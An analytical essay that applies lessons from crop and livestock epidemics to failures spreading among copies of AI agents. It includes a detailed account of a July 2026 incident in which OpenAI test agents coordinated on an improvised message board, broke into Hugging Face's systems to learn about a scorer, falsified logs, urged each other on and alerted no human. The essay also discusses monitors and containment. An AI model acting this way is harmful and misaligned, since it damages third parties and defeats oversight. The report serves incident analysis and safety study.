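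Differences in susceptibility slow an epidemic because the most susceptible people tend to catch the disease first, and those who remain are harder to infect. Suppose that R starts at 2.5, everyone mixes at random, and recovery brings lasting immunity. If everyone is equally susceptible, the outbreak keeps growing until 60% of people have caught the disease, and 89% eventually catch it. If half of the people are nine times as susceptible as the other half, with the same starting R, the outbreak stops growing at about 38% and eventually reaches about 59%. Nearly three-quarters of the less susceptible half never catch the disease.

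Copies with the same weights start out equally susceptible, but they don't stay that way. In the experiments described earlier, idle agents picked up failures more easily than busy ones. This difference comes from the agents' circumstances, as it would for identical crops in a wet field and a dry one, and it could disappear if all the copies ran out of work at once.

### How much does diversity protect?

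Biologists call the greater vulnerability of uniform populations the monoculture effect. *Host genetic diversity limits parasite success beyond agricultural systems* (Ekroth, Rafaluk-Mohr and King, 2019) examined the effect outside farming and found that parasites did moderately worse in more diverse populations. *Does genetic diversity protect host populations from parasites?* (Gibson and Nguyen, 2020) combined 102 studies of crops, animals and other hosts. Different studies measured parasitism as the share of hosts infected, the number of parasites per host, or deaths.

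| Type of study | Parasitism in more diverse populations | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments on crops | 51% lower | 42–58% lower |
| Experiments on other hosts | 18% lower | 1–32% lower |
| Surveys of wild populations | No consistent difference | – |

Diversity may protect crops more than wild hosts because crop resistance often depends on a single gene, and because agronomists know which varieties resist which diseases and can choose mixtures on that basis. In the wild, parasites may also change the diversity of their hosts. If they mainly attack the most common type, heavily infected populations can become more diverse, which would hide any protective effect in a survey.

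The most recent analysis, *Conventional Wisdom Revised in Terms of a Diversity‐Uncertainty Model* (Paplauskas, 2026), found a smaller average effect. It reanalysed 211 comparisons from both earlier reviews, leaving out plants. Diversity reduced parasite success by an average of 0.29 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.02 to 0.57). The reduction was statistically significant only for parasites that infect a single host species.

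If this carries over to copies, which is an extrapolation, mixing several models would protect an operator best against failures that depend on a quirk of one model, such as the hidden associations between numbers and animals. It would help less against a corrupted search result that could mislead any model. Because different models share many of their errors, the benefit against an unfamiliar failure might be closer to the 18% than to the 51%. An operator that had tested its models against a known failure could, like the agronomist, choose models that resist it.

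Paplauskas also predicts that when both hosts and parasites are uniform, outbreaks will vary widely in size, since a parasite will suit either nearly every host or hardly any. A shared defect makes the number of failed copies vary in much the same way. The evidence is weak. For single-host parasites, greater host diversity did seem to make outcomes vary less when the parasites were uniform, but chance could explain this.

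### The corn blight of 1970

To produce hybrid corn seed, growers must stop the mother plants from pollinating themselves. American seed companies used to pay workers to remove the tassels, which carry the pollen. By the 1960s they had mostly switched to plants with Texas cytoplasm, a variant of the material outside the cell nucleus that prevents plants from making pollen. By 1970 roughly 85% of American corn had it.

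The hybrids' nuclear genes varied, so they did not look like a monoculture, but nearly all of them had the same Texas cytoplasm, which a plant inherits from its mother. The fungus that causes southern corn leaf blight has several races. Race O infects all types of corn, while race T is especially virulent on Texas cytoplasm, according to *Odyssey of environmental and microbial interventions in maize crop improvement*. Race T makes a toxin that acts on a protein in the plant's mitochondria. The same protein is closely tied to the lack of pollen, which seed companies had chosen to save labour, so choosing that trait also made the crop vulnerable to race T.

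*Digital decision support integrated with diagnostics and precision fungicide application* puts the damage from the 1970–71 epidemic at 15% of the yield and more than a billion dollars. The loss was far smaller than the vulnerable share of the crop, mainly because the blight needs warm, wet weather and much of the Corn Belt did not get enough. Even so, a population can vary in most respects and still be uniform in the one that matters. An operator could give copies many different instructions, tools and personalities while running them all on the same weights.

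Researchers in the Philippines had already reported in the early 1960s that plants with Texas cytoplasm were unusually susceptible to the blight, but American growers saw little sign of this in their own fields. As with the flaw behind the CrowdStrike outage, nothing there had yet triggered the weakness.

The United States recovered by replacing the seed. Companies went back to using normal cytoplasm and removing tassels, and grew extra seed over the winter in warmer places. Normal-cytoplasm seed was still short in 1971, so many farmers planted mixtures, but the supply was largely restored by 1972. *Recent advances in the population biology and management of maize* reports that South Africa also withdrew Texas cytoplasm from its breeding programmes after its own outbreak in 1974.

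An operator of copied minds could replace a vulnerable population far faster than a seed company can, but only if it already had a replacement. American breeders still had plants with normal cytoplasm. An operator would similarly have to keep a different model or lineage available and test it regularly on current work, since an archived mind might not know how to use tools introduced after it was saved.

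### When the replacement is a clone too

In the first half of the twentieth century, most exported bananas were Gros Michel, a cloned variety. A soil fungus that causes Panama disease ruined so many plantations that exporters switched to another cloned variety, Cavendish, which resisted it. Cavendish plants are sterile, so growers multiply them from shoots or tissue culture, which makes the plants nearly identical genetically.

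A fungal strain called tropical race 4 (TR4) kills Cavendish bananas by entering through the roots and blocking the vessels that carry water. It spread through Southeast Asia and reached Australia in the 1990s, Mozambique by 2013 and Colombia in 2019. No fungicide cures an infected plant, and spores can survive in the soil for decades. Cavendish still supplies nearly all banana exports, and exporters have no other variety ready that resists TR4 and ships and sells as well. Australia approved a genetically modified, resistant Cavendish in 2024, and growers in Taiwan have used partly resistant variants for years.

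Replacing a population of copies with another uniform population would carry the same risk, because the new copies might resist the failure that ruined the old ones but all succumb to the next. The old population's shared files could also pass problems on to the new copies, much as contaminated soil can infect a new crop.

### Sentinel plots for soybean rust

Soybean rust is a fungal disease whose spores can travel hundreds of kilometres on the wind. It reached the continental United States in late 2004, probably with Hurricane Ivan. Before the next growing season, the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) and its partners set up a network of small sentinel plots, 906 of them in 2005.

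The sentinel plots were in major soybean areas and in places warm enough for the fungus to survive the winter. Some were patches of kudzu, a wild vine that also catches rust. Isard, Barnes and colleagues (2011) explain in *Predicting Soybean Rust Incursions into the North American Continental Interior* that most soybean plots contained two varieties, one typical of the area and one that matures earlier, and that growers planted them one or two weeks before the surrounding fields. Like the copies that receive an update a day early, these soybeans were exposed to the hazard first but were the same species as the rest.

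Inspectors picked 100 leaves from each plot, usually weekly once the plants began to flower. In most states they kept the leaves in a laboratory for a day or two so that the fungus would produce spores, then examined them under a microscope. *A Coordinated Effort to Manage Soybean Rust in North America* (Sikora, Allen and colleagues, 2014) reports that this can reveal rust from three or four pustules on a leaflet, which scouts in a field could easily miss. A public map showed where inspectors had found rust and where they had looked without finding it, together with advice from each state's specialists.

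Whether this was worth the money depends on what farmers would have done without it. The USDA Economic Research Service's *The Value of Plant Disease Early-Warning Systems* compares three choices:

| Choice | Cost if rust arrives | Cost if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Spray in advance | 1% of the yield and $25.63 an acre | $25.63 an acre |
| Monitor, and spray if rust appears | 7% of the yield and $20.52 an acre | $6.71 an acre |
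| Do nothing | 25% of the yield | Nothing |

For a typical Corn Belt farm, it was best to do nothing if the chance of rust was below 19%, to monitor if it was between 19% and 63%, and to spray in advance if it was above 63%. A forecast is most useful to a farmer near one of these thresholds, because it is most likely to change the decision. Similarly, an operator gains nothing from sentinels if it would pause every copy at the first rumour or would never pause any.

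The Economic Research Service estimated that the network was worth $11 million to farmers in 2005 if its forecasts removed 20% of their uncertainty, and $299 million if they removed 80%. The network cost between $2.6 million and almost $5 million. But the benefits were estimated with a model, and nobody had measured how good the forecasts were. *Soybean rust PIPE* (2011), a summary on phys.org, reports savings of $209–299 million every year since 2005. That is almost exactly the model's range for high-quality forecasts in 2005 alone, so the summary probably applies the same estimate to later years.

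Isard and colleagues cite a figure of about $200 million a year and credit the network with sparing millions of acres from unnecessary spraying. Three-quarters of the crop advisers surveyed in 2007 had visited its website. But American soybean growers used 116% more leaf fungicide per hectare in 2015 than in 2005, according to *Modeling the relationship between estimated fungicide use and disease-associated yield losses*. They might have sprayed even more without the network, and they also spray against other diseases, so the savings remain uncertain.

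A network that mostly reports good news is hard to keep funded. CropLife's *Rallying To Save Rust Alert System* reports that the federal agency that paid about 75% of the costs decided the system was in "maintenance mode" and no longer eligible for funding. In 2013 the programme planned to keep its plots in the Gulf Coast states and drop those in three other states. Georgia's plots continued with money from growers and, after the mild winter of 2019–20, detected rust earlier than in any previous year of monitoring there (Temple, *Georgia's Sentinel Plots Catch Early Appearance of Asian Soybean Rust*).

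Isard and colleagues proposed saving money by testing rainwater for spores. Spores land weeks before pustules appear, and the test can detect one or two of them in a sample, but it does not show whether they are alive. Similarly, an operator that scanned messages instead of copies might find a harmful message before any copy had failed, but would not know whether the message could infect a copy.

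### The 1,900-foot rule

When inspectors find a plant disease, they often destroy the healthy plants around it too. This resembles ring vaccination but is harsher, and its success depends heavily on the size of the ring.

Citrus canker is a bacterial disease that blemishes fruit, makes it drop early, and spreads from tree to tree in wind-driven rain. When it returned to Florida in the 1990s, officials at first removed every citrus tree within 125 feet of a diseased one, but the disease kept spreading beyond that distance. Tim Gottwald and colleagues then mapped diseased trees around Miami and measured how far each new case was from the trees already known to be diseased. Roughly 95% of the cases that appeared within 30 days were less than 1,900 feet (579 metres) away, and Florida adopted that distance as its new removal radius.

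The new circle covered about 260 acres instead of about one. It took in thousands of gardens, and many homeowners went to court to save healthy trees, which delayed the removals. The radius was based on 30 days of spread, and each delay gave the bacteria more time than that. Then the hurricanes of 2004 and 2005 spread the disease much further than it had travelled in the ordinary weather when Gottwald's team measured it. According to *Citrus Canker Pathogen, Its Mechanism of Infection, Eradication, and Impacts*, Florida dropped the rule in January 2006 because it was no longer economically sustainable. *Loop-Mediated Isothermal Amplification Assay for the Detection of Citrus Canker* puts the number of commercial trees removed at 1.56 million. Counts that include later years and garden trees are several times higher, yet the disease is still present in Florida.

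Measuring the spread was sensible, but containing 95% of new cases may not be the right target. *Optimising and Communicating Options for the Control of Invasive Plant Disease* counts all the trees lost, whether to the disease or to the removals. A small removal radius lets the disease escape, while with a very large one the removals themselves destroy the grove. For huanglongbing, a citrus disease that insects carry, any radius between 32 and 90 metres kept the risk of losing more than 40% of the trees below 10%. *Risk‐based management of invading plant disease* calls the usual fixed radius "rather unsophisticated" and proposes choosing which plants to remove by the risk they pose.

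An operator could measure distance in steps along the contact graph. Suppose that by the time the operator acts, each infected copy has infected three others. Of these, 70% are its direct contacts, 25% are one step further away, and 5% are elsewhere because the graph missed a channel. Pausing only the direct contacts would leave 0.9 new cases per case outside the ring, so the outbreak would barely shrink. Pausing the second layer as well would leave 0.15. If each copy has ten new contacts, the larger ring contains 110 copies instead of ten. A radius measured on ordinary days would be useless if somebody sent an infected file to everyone, which would be the equivalent of a hurricane.

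### Neighbouring farms in 2001

Foot-and-mouth disease had spread widely through Britain before anyone noticed it in February 2001. Animals can be infectious before they have visible blisters, so vets who slaughtered only sick herds were always late. In late March the government adopted a stricter rule, which required that animals on infected farms be slaughtered within 24 hours of diagnosis and those on neighbouring farms within 48.

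The proposal came from mathematical models, and *Wrong, but Useful* records how the government's chief scientific adviser, David King, defended them to Parliament. He insisted that the models were based on data from this outbreak, and cited a figure of 17% for neighbouring farms. If this was the share that would have caught the disease, the policy killed the animals on about five healthy farms for each one that was or would have been infected.

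By the end of the UK's 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic, the disease had infected 2,026 farms, and the authorities had culled the animals on another 8,570 as a precaution (*Forecasting the 2001 Foot-and-Mouth Disease Epidemic in the UK*). Estimates of the number of animals killed to control the disease range from just over two million to the 4.2 million in *Parallels, differences and lessons*.

Tildesley, Bessell and colleagues later simulated the epidemic under different policies in *The role of pre-emptive culling in the control of foot-and-mouth disease* (2009). In the simulations, culling all neighbouring farms led to fewer farms losing their animals, even counting the healthy farms culled. For local outbreaks in areas with many animals, culling in a wider ring reduced the number further.

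In 2006 the virologist Paul Kitching and colleagues argued that the epidemic had begun to decline before the cull of neighbouring farms could have had much effect. A ban on moving livestock and faster slaughter on infected farms may have contributed more to the decline. One of the main models matched the regional pattern of spread well, but its simulations captured only about 12% of the individual farms that reported cases, partly because of chance (*The performance of approximations of farm contiguity*). Even so, a model can be good enough to show that some ring is needed without reliably identifying which farms belong in it.

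The simulations by Tildesley and colleagues are a fair answer to the claim that culling neighbouring herds was pointless, but they depend on assumptions about spread that the critics dispute. Britain could not rerun the 2001 epidemic without the cull, but an operator with saved checkpoints could come closer by replaying an outbreak among isolated software copies with different containment rings.

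Britain's previous cattle epidemic, BSE or mad cow disease, spread through contaminated feed and had killed almost 200,000 cattle by the end of the 1990s, as *The model crisis* recounts. The remedy was to change the feed, and culling neighbouring herds would have done nothing. Among copied minds, BSE is closer to a faulty update than to a failure that spreads from one copy to another.

### Hosts that can object

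Farm diseases usually give people more time to respond than copies would. Rust takes at least a week to produce spores on a new leaf, and a 48-hour culling deadline made sense for foot-and-mouth. An operator of copies might have only minutes, so it would have to plan its containment rings before an outbreak.

For ordinary software, however, the ring could be much wider, because a paused copy, unlike a culled cow, can resume with only time lost. Pausing four or five healthy copies for every infected one might be acceptable if all of them were back at work an hour later.

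If copies are digital people, agriculture is no guide to how they may be treated. Soybeans have no interests, and although cattle do, farmers and governments treat them as property and replace them after an outbreak. An operator would be treating a healthy emulation the same way if it deleted her because of whom she had spoken to and started a fresh copy in her place. The fact that the new copy was identical to what she had once been would not excuse this unless the operator had first settled whether an exact copy is the same person.

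Unlike crops, digital people could also report that they feel wrong before an inspector notices anything. Britain paid farmers for the animals it slaughtered, partly so that they would report disease instead of hiding it. A copy who expected a report to lead to her own deletion, or her friends', would have a strong reason to keep quiet, and the operator would lose its earliest warning.

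## What did the July 2026 outbreak among OpenAI's agents show?

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part in breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They coordinated on a message board that agents had improvised, and none of them told a human about it. Unlike in the experiments described earlier, nobody planted the first case, so the incident is better evidence of how a failure might start and grow among copies by itself.

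OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published the same day, gave an outside account of what the agents did and why. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment apart from about $400,000 of free computing credit, but OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public. Their investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, so most of what is known about May and the days after the break-in comes from OpenAI.

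### Who noticed what, and when

OpenAI meant to keep most of the agents apart by running them in sandboxes, which are sealed environments. But the agents could reach one shared server, which supplied software packages. On 12 May an agent in training needed a file it could not get, so it left a note on the server asking other agents for it. The next day other agents found notes like this and began adding their own.

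| Date | What there was to notice | Who noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | A team at OpenAI | The leaders who later handled the July outage did not grasp the board's significance |
| 27 June | Scanning of OpenAI's research network | A monitoring tool, then on-call staff | Staff traced it to an evaluation and found the board, but advised that the evaluation need not stop |
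| 4–5 July | The package server failed under the agents' activity | Monitoring systems, then security staff | Staff rebuilt the server, which also erased the board |
| By 13 July | Intruders in Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face | It shut them out and disclosed the breach on 16 July |
| 19 July | Unusual use of the package server's accounts | A monitoring tool | OpenAI began stopping the evaluation that day |
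| 20 July | Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | OpenAI, then Hugging Face | The companies realised that they were investigating the same incident |

The last step resembled two health departments comparing patient lists. OpenAI asked Hugging Face about the credentials, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after its own breach. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's package server during its investigation.

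### How the board came back

OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. In one of them, ExploitGym, an agent must attack a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a secret string called a flag. By the afternoon of 8 July, agents had started a new board on the rebuilt server. That evening, another agent that did not know about this board started a second, which became the main one.

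Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted there, so the number had doubled about every 31 minutes. The number took another three hours to reach 76. Growth resumed when OpenAI launched more agents on 10 and 11 July, as an epidemic can grow again when new susceptible people move into a town.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task without solving it. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. They spent days looking for ways to deceive the scorer. OpenAI's version made no such check, so according to Wijk and colleagues the agents could have passed by just submitting the flag.

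OpenAI (2026) said in its first public statement, on 21 July, that the agents had broken into Hugging Face to get the test solutions. Wijk and colleagues later found that most of the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. If that is right, hundreds of agents attacked another company largely to get around a check that did not exist.

### How many cases were there?

The number of cases depends on how a case is defined. About 1,200 agents took part in the main board between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them (58%) took part in the attack. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at the time joined in, so many of the agents that didn't take part had probably stopped running before the attack began.

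The total number of agents is less certain because OpenAI redacted the exact figure, saying only that it launched "tens of thousands" in these experiments. If there were 20,000, about 6% of them used the board, and if there were 90,000, only 1.3% did. An outside investigator therefore can't calculate what share of the exposed agents became cases.

About 95% of the attacking agents ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. The rest, about 5%, ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards on both models for the evaluation.

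Investigators searched for use of the main board and obtained 1,196 transcripts, of which 122, or about 10%, came from GPT-5.6 Sol. By these rounded figures, roughly 30% of GPT-5.6 Sol's agents on the board joined the attack, compared with about 60% of the research model's. GPT-5.6 Sol may have been more resistant, or its agents may have had less time or finished earlier.

### Contagion or common cause?

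Shared circumstances explain much of why agents came to the board. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among these. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. Agents allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to take part.

Agents also kept inventing the same things separately, as one would expect of copies with the same dispositions facing the same problems. Besides the two boards, Wijk and colleagues describe two agents that each invented personal mailboxes, about five hours apart and apparently without any contact. Other agents adopted the second agent's idea. Later, an agent looked inside another's new mailbox and decided to copy the convention.

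The agents' dispositions may have come from earlier contagion. OpenAI had done part of the research model's training while the first board was in use. It reviewed one of the training runs and found that serious unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, had risen sharply. OpenAI thinks that training reinforced this behaviour and probably made the agents more likely to think of using the server as a message board. If so, a habit that some copies had picked up from others in May became part of the weights that every copy had in July, and erasing the messages could not remove it.

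Common causes do not explain why agents gave up their own chances of success to help others. Some risked crashing their runs so that the rest could learn from the result. One still had a large budget for its task when other agents urged it to finish early for the sake of an experiment. It eventually agreed, reasoning that its prospects were already close to zero. An agent working alone on an impossible task would have had no reason to do either.

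The attack on Hugging Face also spread through the board. About 20% of the active agents were involved until the morning of 11 July, when one agent found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers and another posted instructions for repeating it. Participation then rose to over 90%.

That jump may have happened without agents persuading one another to adopt a new goal. Wijk and colleagues had a language model classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Ninety-seven wanted access to the scorer or information about it, while only 25 mentioned an assignment from another agent and 21 a wish to help the group. Most seem to have already wanted this and learned from the board that they could now get it. Closing the board would have helped whether or not agents were persuaded, but training them to resist persuasion might have had little effect on those that already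 had the goal.

In other cases, one agent clearly changed another's mind. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that stopped because it thought it should not harm a real company's systems. It resumed after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A third agent's reasoning cited both the impossible task and its peers' behavior: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

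A few agents decided the attack was unethical and left, and one vetoed a plan to email the owner of a dataset. But when Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 transcripts for agents that thought of alerting a human, they found only three to six, none of which did so. Some treated the board as the proper authority and reported their concerns there.

One coordinating agent came close to being a superspreader. It sent hundreds of assignments, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work traceable to it. Isolating it early might have slowed the outbreak, but probably would not have stopped it for long. Its share of all assignments fell from about 20% on 9 July to about 5% on 11 July as other coordinators became active.

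Early on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including all 11 that investigators had identified as the attack's most important coordinators, and activity then dropped sharply. Wijk and colleagues do not know why the agents stopped, but suspect that an outside process ended their runs. The largest reduction in the outbreak may have been an accident.

### What the records can settle

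Wijk and colleagues took 100 random messages from the board and found the exact action that sent 93 of them and the probable sender of another six. They could often see which agents had read a message and what those agents thought about it. Investigators rarely have such a detailed contact graph for a human disease.

These records can show that an agent read a post and then acted on it, but not what the same agent would have done otherwise. The transcripts came only from agents that had used the board or shown signs of the intrusion, so there is no comparison group of agents that had the same impossible tasks but never found the board. Wijk and colleagues also could not restart clean copies of the research model, because OpenAI had locked it away after the incident. The evidence therefore supports both contagion and common cause but does not show how much each contributed.

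In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, an agent also falsified the log to show a result that its command had not produced. All the examples that Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests, and the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer rather than human investigators. But more skilful alterations would have been harder to find, and the search missed at least one known case.

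OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the altered results in the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined, unless the graders and monitors use a different record. Neither OpenAI nor Wijk and colleagues resolve this discrepancy.

A tracer should therefore keep the main record where copies can't write to it, and compare it with other evidence. The agents' written reasoning was useful here because they described their tampering in it quite openly. Names on the board were less reliable because anyone could post under any name, and one agent accidentally impersonated another. By 13 July, at least 19 agents had published cryptographic keys so that others could check who had sent a message.

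Technical resets also left gaps, because an agent whose sandbox crashed and restarted could return to an earlier state and lose its recent memory while its messages stayed on the board. One agent was puzzled to find messages it did not remember sending. A copy restored to a checkpoint could likewise be exposed again through its own earlier notes.

The material was far too long for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, to read most of it. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and in one case failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour had been malicious. They saw no sign that it lied to them, but they doubt they would have noticed if it had.

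### How good was the response?

Two weeks before the break-in, OpenAI had much of the information it needed. On 27 June its staff knew that agents in an evaluation were scanning the network and using an improvised message board. The scanning may have looked normal, because agents in a hacking test can be expected to probe computers. But the agents were supposed to be isolated, so any communication between them should have been alarming. OpenAI now accepts that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response".

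The people who saw the signs had no shared case definition. One group saw an agent posting messages, another saw network scanning, and a third saw a server failure. A hospital could face the same difficulty if three wards recorded one disease as a rash, a fever and a staffing problem. OpenAI says that such behaviour did not fit neatly into its existing categories of safety and security incidents.

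The server rebuild in early July fixed several security weaknesses and unintentionally removed the place where the agents met. But OpenAI then restarted the evaluations with a similar shared server, the same impossible tasks, and a model that rarely gave up, which restored the conditions for another outbreak.

Erasing the board did not guarantee that later agents would be unaffected. On 19 July, agents running on another unreleased model found keys and code that earlier agents had left on the rebuilt server, and used them to regain control of it. The failure spread from one model to another through a contaminated environment, without anyone having to send the later agents a message.

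Hugging Face noticed the harm before OpenAI did. It had shut the agents out by 13 July, six days before the alert that led OpenAI to stop them. By then the agents were attacking OpenAI's own systems, and the alert concerned those attacks rather than Hugging Face. A surveillance system has failed at its main task if victims elsewhere detect the outbreak first.

OpenAI acted faster once it understood the problem. Its staff began stopping the evaluation about five and a half hours after the alert on 19 July, but by then agents had gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. It then traced lineage as well as contacts. By 23 July it had reported shutting down every use of the research model's family, and two days later it also stopped training and running models derived from the one responsible. On 29 July it found and shut down a saved version it had missed.

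Outsiders had to wait longer for information, and the full reports appeared about five weeks after OpenAI first disclosed its role. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) describes calls for a fuller account on 24 July, when OpenAI had promised a report but given no date. The next day, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to release the details so that others could study them, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. Other companies running similar agents could have used an earlier warning about message boards, even if the rest of the investigation took time.

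### What OpenAI plans to change

OpenAI has removed the package server from the research environment involved and is isolating its sandboxes more strictly, which would reduce exposure in the epidemic model described earlier. It is also training models to stop safely when a task is impossible, which would reduce seeding, and to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority to give them, which would reduce adoption. New rules will list the behaviours staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents. This list would give teams something close to a common case definition.

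Some of the largest reductions may come from safeguards that OpenAI already had. In early tests, agents running with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses for its public products were more than 100 times less likely to attack computer infrastructure during ExploitGym. This supports the view that the evaluation's setup was one of the common causes, but it does not show how well the same safeguards would work when hundreds of other agents are urging an agent to join in.

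OpenAI is also extending the monitors that read its models' written reasoning. It says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI has since improved its detection of these failures by studying them closely, and the next failure may look different. OpenAI also gives no false alarm rate.

Under the new rules, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. For the most severe alerts, staff must then pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An hour's delay would let the number of agents using the main board roughly quadruple if it grew as fast as it did at first. That would be tolerable if the monitors caught the first few messages, but much less so if they detected the activity only when dozens of agents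 were involved. OpenAI eventually wants severe alerts to trigger a shutdown automatically.

All of this monitoring depends on agents continuing to reason openly. In July they wrote down their plans to cheat, their doubts and their attempts to alter the record, and at least one thought its reasoning might not be logged. Copies that had learned that their reasoning was logged could be much harder to monitor.
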